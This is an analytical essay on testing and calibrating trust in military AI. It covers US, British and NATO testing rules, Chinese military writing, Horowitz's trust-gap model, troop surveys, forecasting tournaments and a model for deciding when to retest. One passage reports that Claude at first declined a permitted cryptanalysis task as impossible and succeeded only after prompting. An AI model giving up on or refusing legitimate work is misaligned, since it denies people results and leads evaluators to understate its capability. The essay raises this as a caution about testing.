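| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Binding within the Pentagon | Realistic tests of autonomous weapons, and new tests after changes | The acceptable error rate |
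| Britain's JSP 936 (2024) | Binding within the Ministry of Defence | Testing and assurance of AI throughout its life | Measures and limits for each project |
| NATO's principles of responsible use (2021) | Political commitment | Testing within well-defined uses | How members test and what counts as a pass |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Not legally binding | Rigorous testing, and training against automation bias | How to tell whether the training worked |
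| Pentagon's Responsible AI principles (2021) | A memo, not an instruction | Verification and real-time monitoring | Most of the detail |

Directive 3000.09 comes closest to requiring measurement. It requires weapons to work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It also makes DOT&E responsible for judging whether weapons under its oversight have met the testing standards, so cuts to that office weaken the directive even if its text stays the same. Because the directive covers weapons, it largely excludes targeting aids such as Maven. In his January strategy, Hegseth told the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with the new priorities, so this guidance may change.

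JSP 936 is broader, since it covers AI across British defence, including software that only gives advice. It assigns senior officers to oversee responsible use. NATO revised its AI strategy in 2024 and called for a shared testing and evaluation network, which could help smaller members that can't afford their own.

The Political Declaration, which the United States launched and more than 50 states have endorsed, is unusual in mentioning automation bias. It calls on states to train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, to reduce the risk of this bias. But the clause only states an aim, so a government could meet it with a one-hour lecture and never measure how often its officers follow wrong advice. It also doesn't mention the opposite error of rejecting good advice. A stronger version would ask states to test users with both planted errors and strange-looking advice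 that is correct.

None of the rules in the table sets a general maximum error rate, and none should, because the acceptable rate depends on the consequences of each error. The rules could still require every programme to write down its own limit before testing and report the result to someone outside the programme.

Negotiators in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional arms for more than a decade. The current expert group had a mandate to draw up elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so any participating state can block a stricter text. Even if the group agreed on elements, they would not bind armed forces until governments wrote them into a treaty or their own rules.

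### Doubts in Chinese military writing

Chinese military writers also have doubts about AI, although American advocates of speed often point to China, which has not endorsed the Political Declaration. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. The writers worried about poor data, weak sensors and networks, inadequate testing, and whether commanders could trust systems whose reasoning they could not follow.

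These articles are better evidence of what is being debated than of what Chinese forces do. Some writers may stress weaknesses to win funding for their own research, and the most sensitive test results will not appear in a public journal. The articles also predate today's models. An American planner who took them as proof that Chinese AI is unreliable could miss real progress.

The doubts nevertheless weaken the claim that China will field whatever it builds and gain an advantage over anyone who stops to test. Chinese commanders also lose if their software mistakes a fishing boat for a destroyer, and they have had fewer chances to find such faults in recent combat. If their doubts lead them to test better, their systems may come to deserve more trust, and the United States would gain little from having fielded its own sooner.

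## Keeping beliefs up to date as AI changes

Independent tests and honest failure reports show an institution how well a system worked when testers tried it. That knowledge goes out of date as suppliers change their models, opponents adapt and units move to new places. An institution can come to trust a system too much or too little just by keeping a belief that used to be right.

### Hype, disappointment and calibration

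Horowitz argues that beliefs about a new technology tend to go through three stages. In the hype stage, people expect more than the technology can deliver, so automation bias is most likely then. Accidents and disappointments then lower their expectations while the technology keeps improving, until it is better than its reputation. Horowitz calls this the trust gap. Eventually knowledge and experience bring expectations into line with performance.

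Horowitz builds on the research firm Gartner's "hype cycle", in which inflated expectations give way to disillusionment and then to productive use. Comparing expectations with actual performance at each stage shows how quickly an error can reverse. Suppose officers expect software to be right 90 percent of the time when it is right 60 percent of the time. After a bad accident they expect 50 percent, but by then a new version is right 80 percent of the time, so they underestimate it by 30 points, as much as they had overestimated the old one.

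Horowitz thinks the risk is greatest when enthusiasm leads militaries to field an algorithm that still has serious reliability problems. During the trust gap, the main danger is that they pass over one that works.

### Where the account breaks down

Horowitz calls his model notional and offers no measurements of how military trust has changed over time. He also points out that some technologies don't go through a period of hype. DVD and MP3 players improved slowly and steadily, and expectations rose with them.

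The order of the stages can vary too. In Horowitz's model, institutions start with over-trust. Individuals may start with under-trust, since the nine-country aircraft experiment suggests that people new to AI are warier of it than those who know a little. Both can be true if leaders are excited and operators are wary. Maven's leaders, for example, had high hopes for its first software, but special operators in Somalia disconnected it.

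In the Texas National Security Review interview, Horowitz says that hardly anyone will rely on an algorithm that is no better than a coin flip, but that people are tempted to stop questioning one that is right nine times out of ten. If he is right, automation bias may grow as AI improves and peak long after the hype has passed.

An institution can also be at different stages for different uses of AI. A headquarters might accept a chatbot's summaries without question while refusing to use image-analysis software that outperforms its analysts. Accidents can send an institution back to an earlier stage. Horowitz suggests that the backlash against early failures helped cause the "AI winters", periods when investment in AI dried up.

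AI may change too fast for trust in it to stay calibrated. Horowitz expects that better algorithms will cause fewer accidents and that operators may gain confidence in them sooner. But experience with one version is only partial evidence about the next. If a supplier replaces its model every ten weeks and a unit needs six weeks to collect enough checked cases, the unit has a sound estimate of the current model's performance for only four weeks in every ten. For the other six, it relies mostly on what it learned about the previous model.

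Even the meaning of "AI" changes. Horowitz observes that people stop calling things AI once computers have learned to do them, such as playing chess. An institution may therefore be well calibrated about the AI of ten years ago but have to start calibrating again for what it calls AI today.

### Rifles and drones

Horowitz's example of a trust gap comes from the American Civil War. Breech-loading rifles, which a soldier loads from the rear of the barrel, and repeating rifles, which fire several shots between reloads, were mature technologies when the war began in 1861, but leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders they knew. Horowitz cites research by Adam Jungdahl and Julia Macdonald, who found that the delay in adopting the new rifles probably harmed the army's performance.

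Distrust may explain only part of the delay. James Ripley, who ran the army's Ordnance Department until 1863, had to arm hundreds of thousands of recruits quickly. Muzzle-loaders were cheaper and faster to make, while repeating rifles needed special cartridges. A general who believed every claim about the new rifles might still have ordered many of the old ones in 1861. To separate distrust from shortage, a historian would have to ask which the generals would have chosen if both had been available at the same price. Similarly, a unit that doesn't use a chatbot because it has no secure computers to run it on isn't necessarily under-trusting AI.

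Horowitz also cites a survey by Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider of about 450 American troops who help direct air strikes from the ground. The troops, surveyed in 2014 and early 2015, preferred crewed aircraft to drones, even when both had identical capabilities. In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018), Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence that a drone can do the job from willingness to use it. They call this willingness "trust", although it is closer to reliance.

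This was a missed advance only if drones were at least as good for the task, which Macdonald and Schneider did not set out to test. These drones also have human pilots on the ground, so the respondents may have objected to the pilots' distance from the fighting rather than to automation. On average, only 20 percent of the strikes they had directed involved drones. Respondents with more drone experience favoured drones slightly more, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

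*Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018) answered the survey with combat records. Almost 90 percent of the survey's respondents had preferred crewed aircraft when the enemy was near and the risk of friendly fire was high. Yet in the battle for Sirte in Libya, more than 70 percent of strikes by Reaper drones were dangerously close to friendly troops, some within 25 metres. Ground commanders have to give explicit permission for such strikes, so they must have had considerable confidence in the drones. Several of the paper's writers were drone pilots defending their own community. Controllers can also choose only from the aircraft available, but according to the paper, drone strikes kept increasing even as more crewed fighters arrived.

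Anderson and colleagues' best point is that the survey ended before most of the campaign against Islamic State, in which drones did much of the close work in cities. They compare it to a survey on aircraft carriers conducted in 1940 and published in 1944. CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) also predicted that troops would learn to trust drones. The full study, *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*, appeared in 2019, and Horowitz cited it in 2026, more than a decade after the troops gave their answers. He presents it as history, but a hurried reader could mistake it for what troops think now.

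### What American practitioners think in 2026

In a more recent survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collected answers from 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 percent were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service. More than half named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, and 35 percent named defence and weapons.

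When asked an open question about the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI, respondents most often said that the community underestimates the pace of progress. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one person wrote. Others said that officials think they have more time than they do, and that planning has not caught up with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

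Respondents also thought that the community overestimates AI. Some said the community relies too heavily on language models that still make many errors, and that policymakers can't tell companies' marketing from technical fact. One wrote that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, and underestimate how hard it is to fit language models into military equipment.

A defence planner may expect too much of this year's model and, at the same time, too little of the one that will replace it in two years. Testing the current model would correct his view of it, but he also needs to schedule a test of its successor.

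The survey is weaker evidence about what the whole community believes. The institute recruited people through professional networks and referrals, and 111 of the 350 it invited took part. Those who care about AI were more likely to answer, and over 93 percent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The results are therefore largely AI specialists' opinions of their colleagues. The question was also worded as if a gap existed, and anyone who saw none could leave it blank. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report "near-universal agreement" that the community underestimates the pace of AI progress, but give no count. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

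Nobody checked whether the respondents' own beliefs were right. An institution could check its officials' beliefs the same way it would check an operator's, by asking them to predict the current model's score on a test before running it.

### A belief about forecasting that expired within a year

Forecasting offers an unusually clear record of a sound belief going out of date. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI bots with professional forecasters on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores since the comparisons began:

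| Period | Professionals' lead over the team of best bots, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The points measure how much probability each team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points is roughly the difference between giving the correct answer a 60 percent chance and giving it 49 percent. A lead of 0.26 points is roughly the difference between 60 percent and 59.8 percent.

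In mid-2025 an intelligence agency had good grounds to think that bots were well behind the professionals and not catching up, because four tournaments had shown no clear relative improvement. By the following spring the professionals' lead had almost gone, and the remaining difference was small enough to be luck. The tournament series has no comparison between those dates, so nobody can say when the bots caught up. An agency that reviewed its opinion once a year could have been wrong for months.

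Some forecasters changed their minds faster than others. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result from a separate comparison with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, from a company that sells human forecasts, disagreed. It said that language models had not equalled its forecasters in a small sample of client work, and cited Metaculus's professionals as having always led "by a large margin". That was a fair description of most of the earlier tournaments, but the gap in the spring questions was only 1.25 points. (Metaculus may not yet have published that result.)

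The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he says this was probably true at the time but no longer is. He works with an AI forecasting company, so both sides of this argument have a commercial interest, but the tournament scores support his change of mind.

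The ten best bots nearly matched the professionals in the summer, but a team of all 274 bots did about 12 points worse. Metaculus also runs its own simple bots, which use the same prompt with many different models. At least one of these made the top ten in every tournament before spring 2026, when none did. An agency that tested only a plain model with a standard prompt would therefore have underestimated the best systems available.

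The scores also do not show how well a bot would do with secret reports about a hostile army. The questions were short-term and mostly concerned public events, on which the bots could search the news. An agency would have to run its own comparison, using questions its analysts face.

### Sixty hours against two years of review

In July 2026 researchers published a serious weakness that an AI model had found in HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes prove who sent a message, and HAWK was meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a competition for new American standards.

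Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher guiding it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the estimated work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody had put HAWK into use.

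Anthropic says that a year earlier language models could not break even the most basic ciphers, so an agency could reasonably have thought in 2025 that they were no threat to a new scheme. Experts also had reason to think HAWK was sound. Both beliefs became outdated at the same time. Two years without a successful attack had shown only that HAWK could resist the people and tools of those years. A military network that nobody has broken into, or a camouflage net that has always worked, also deserves less confidence once opponents have a better tool.

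The same project shows how easily a test can understate what a model can do. Anthropic asked Claude to improve on known attacks against a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At first Claude would not work on the problem because it considered progress impossible. A researcher told it that models tend to give up on such tasks and need a lot of prompting. With further encouragement, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. An evaluator who had stopped at the first refusal would have recorded that the model could not improve on the known attacks.

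Good results on one task don't guarantee equally good results on the next. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, says the HAWK and AES results differ greatly in quality. They also took very different amounts of time to check. Claude found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed almost a month to become confident it was correct. An institution may therefore have to decide how to respond to an advance before anyone has confirmed it.

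### Beliefs about a rival's AI

An institution can test its own systems, but it has to infer what a rival's systems can do from demonstrations, purchases and leaks. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that many conflicts arise from how leaders perceive each other, rather than from real clashes of interest or imbalances of power. They think the same applies to beliefs about AI.

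Defence institutions that underestimate a rival's AI risk being surprised. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at roughly 3 points, down from 17 in 2023. A planner who still relies on the 2023 figure will expect a much weaker rival. Countries can also acquire capabilities from each other. In July 2026, The Insider, Der Spiegel and Le Monde reported a proposal to trade Russian combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI capacity. Ukrainian intelligence says a Russian drone already in use has benefited.

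Overestimating a rival's AI encourages a military to field its own before it is ready. A model's benchmark score shows little about how well an army uses it, and Horowitz considers leading in a technology less than half of what it takes to turn it into military power, with the rest depending on strategy, doctrine and plans for using it. Chinese procurement documents, which CSET has studied, show sustained interest in detecting American ships and satellites. They are good evidence of what China's forces want, but weaker evidence of what they have.

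The harm each error does depends on the decision. Suppose fielding an untested system now would cause 20 points of harm through its mistakes. Testing it for a year first would cause 50 points of harm if a rival already has a working system, and none otherwise. Fielding it now is better only if there is more than a 40 percent chance that the rival has one.

If the evidence supports 25 percent but leaders believe the figure is 60, they will field the system and cause 20 points of harm, when waiting would have caused 12.5 on average. If the evidence supports 60 percent but they believe it is 25, they will wait and suffer 30 points on average instead of 20. The Pentagon's view that moving too slowly is worse than imperfect alignment therefore depends partly on an estimate of its rivals, which may be out of date.

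Two rivals can also mislead each other. If one fields a system early because it fears the other is ahead, the other may take this as proof that the system works and rush to field its own. In the 2026 survey, 54 percent of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7 percent expected AI to reduce the risk.

Analysts can guard against this by keeping separate, dated estimates of what a rival's models can do, what its forces have fielded and how well those forces use it. They should also make predictions they can later check, such as whether a drone swarm will appear in the rival's next major exercise, and record how often they are right. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which countries would share information about what they deploy. That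 could correct some mistaken beliefs, but governments will hesitate to reveal anything that helps a rival, and they may also bluff.

### When to test again

Every recorded belief about a system should include the task, the version, the conditions, the date and the number of trials behind it. The institution can then decide in advance what will make it test again. Four triggers cover most changes:

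| Trigger | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New version | The supplier replaces the model | Try both versions on the same new cases before switching |
| New conditions | A unit moves from farmland to a town, or the first snow falls | Test in those conditions and keep the old figure for the old ones |
| Enemy adaptation | Troops capture a decoy that hides launchers | Test against that decoy and stop relying on the old miss rate for launchers |
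| Elapsed time | Six months have passed since the last test | Check a random sample, even if nothing seems to have changed |

The time limit covers changes that nobody noticed, such as an ageing sensor or a gradual shift in how the enemy hides its vehicles. Six months is only an example. The comparison between forecasters and bots suggests that a year can be too long for language models. Unaltered software working in stable conditions may need testing less often.

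Enemy adaptation is the hardest trigger to spot, because successful deception leaves the screen looking normal. A unit could watch for a sudden fall in the number of launchers the software finds in an area where other intelligence indicates there are many. The enemy may have moved them or found a way to hide them.

The time limit matters most for systems that the institution has rejected. Software in daily use produces new evidence, including complaints about its errors, but a rejected tool produces none, so a bad opinion of it can last for years after it has stopped being true. The institution should keep the tasks that earlier models failed and try them on new models every few months. A few dozen old cases would be enough to show whether a larger test is worthwhile.

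### How much of the old record to keep

After a retest, the institution has to combine the new results with the old ones. Suppose a unit is considering software that marks vehicles. From experience with similar products, its officers expect about 70 percent of the marks to be right, and they agree to count this opinion as 14 successes in 20 trials. In a test, 95 of 100 marks are right. Together these make 109 successes in 120 trials, so the unit's estimate is 91 percent.

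The supplier then installs a new version, which gets 30 of 40 marks right. If k is the share of the old evidence that the unit keeps, its new estimate is

(k × 109 + 30) / (k × 120 + 40)

If the unit keeps all the old evidence, k is 1 and the estimate is 139 in 160, or 87 percent. If it keeps a tenth, the estimate is 40.9 in 52, or 79 percent. Suppose the unit requires 85 percent accuracy for the software's present job. The new version fails if the unit keeps a tenth of the old evidence, but passes if it keeps all of it, because 120 trials' worth of old evidence hides the decline.

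The drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If the new version were still right 91 percent of the time, it would get 30 or fewer of 40 marks right only about 3 times in 1,000. But 40 trials are too few to estimate the new rate precisely, and anything from about 67 to 89 percent is plausible. The unit should restrict the software and test more cases. If 78 of the next 100 marks are right, an estimate that keeps a tenth of the old record will be 78 percent, while one that keeps all of it will still be 83 percent, even after 140 trials of the new version.

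Discounting old evidence makes the estimate less reliable when nothing important has changed. If the new version is as good as the old one but gets only 34 of 40 right through bad luck, the estimate falls to 86 percent with a tenth of the old record and to 89 percent with all of it. The unit should therefore keep more of the old evidence after a minor update than after a complete replacement of the model. If it has recorded how much each past update changed the results, it can use those records to decide how much to keep.

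It should choose k before it sees the new results. Otherwise the software's supporters will argue for using the full record, and its critics for using none of it, to get the answer they want.

The same method can reveal an improvement. Suppose an older image-recognition model was right in 60 of 100 cases and its replacement is right in 36 of 40. Counting all the results equally gives an estimated accuracy of 69 percent, which may seem too low to justify more testing. Counting the older model's results at a tenth of their weight gives 84 percent, which is a good reason to run a larger test.
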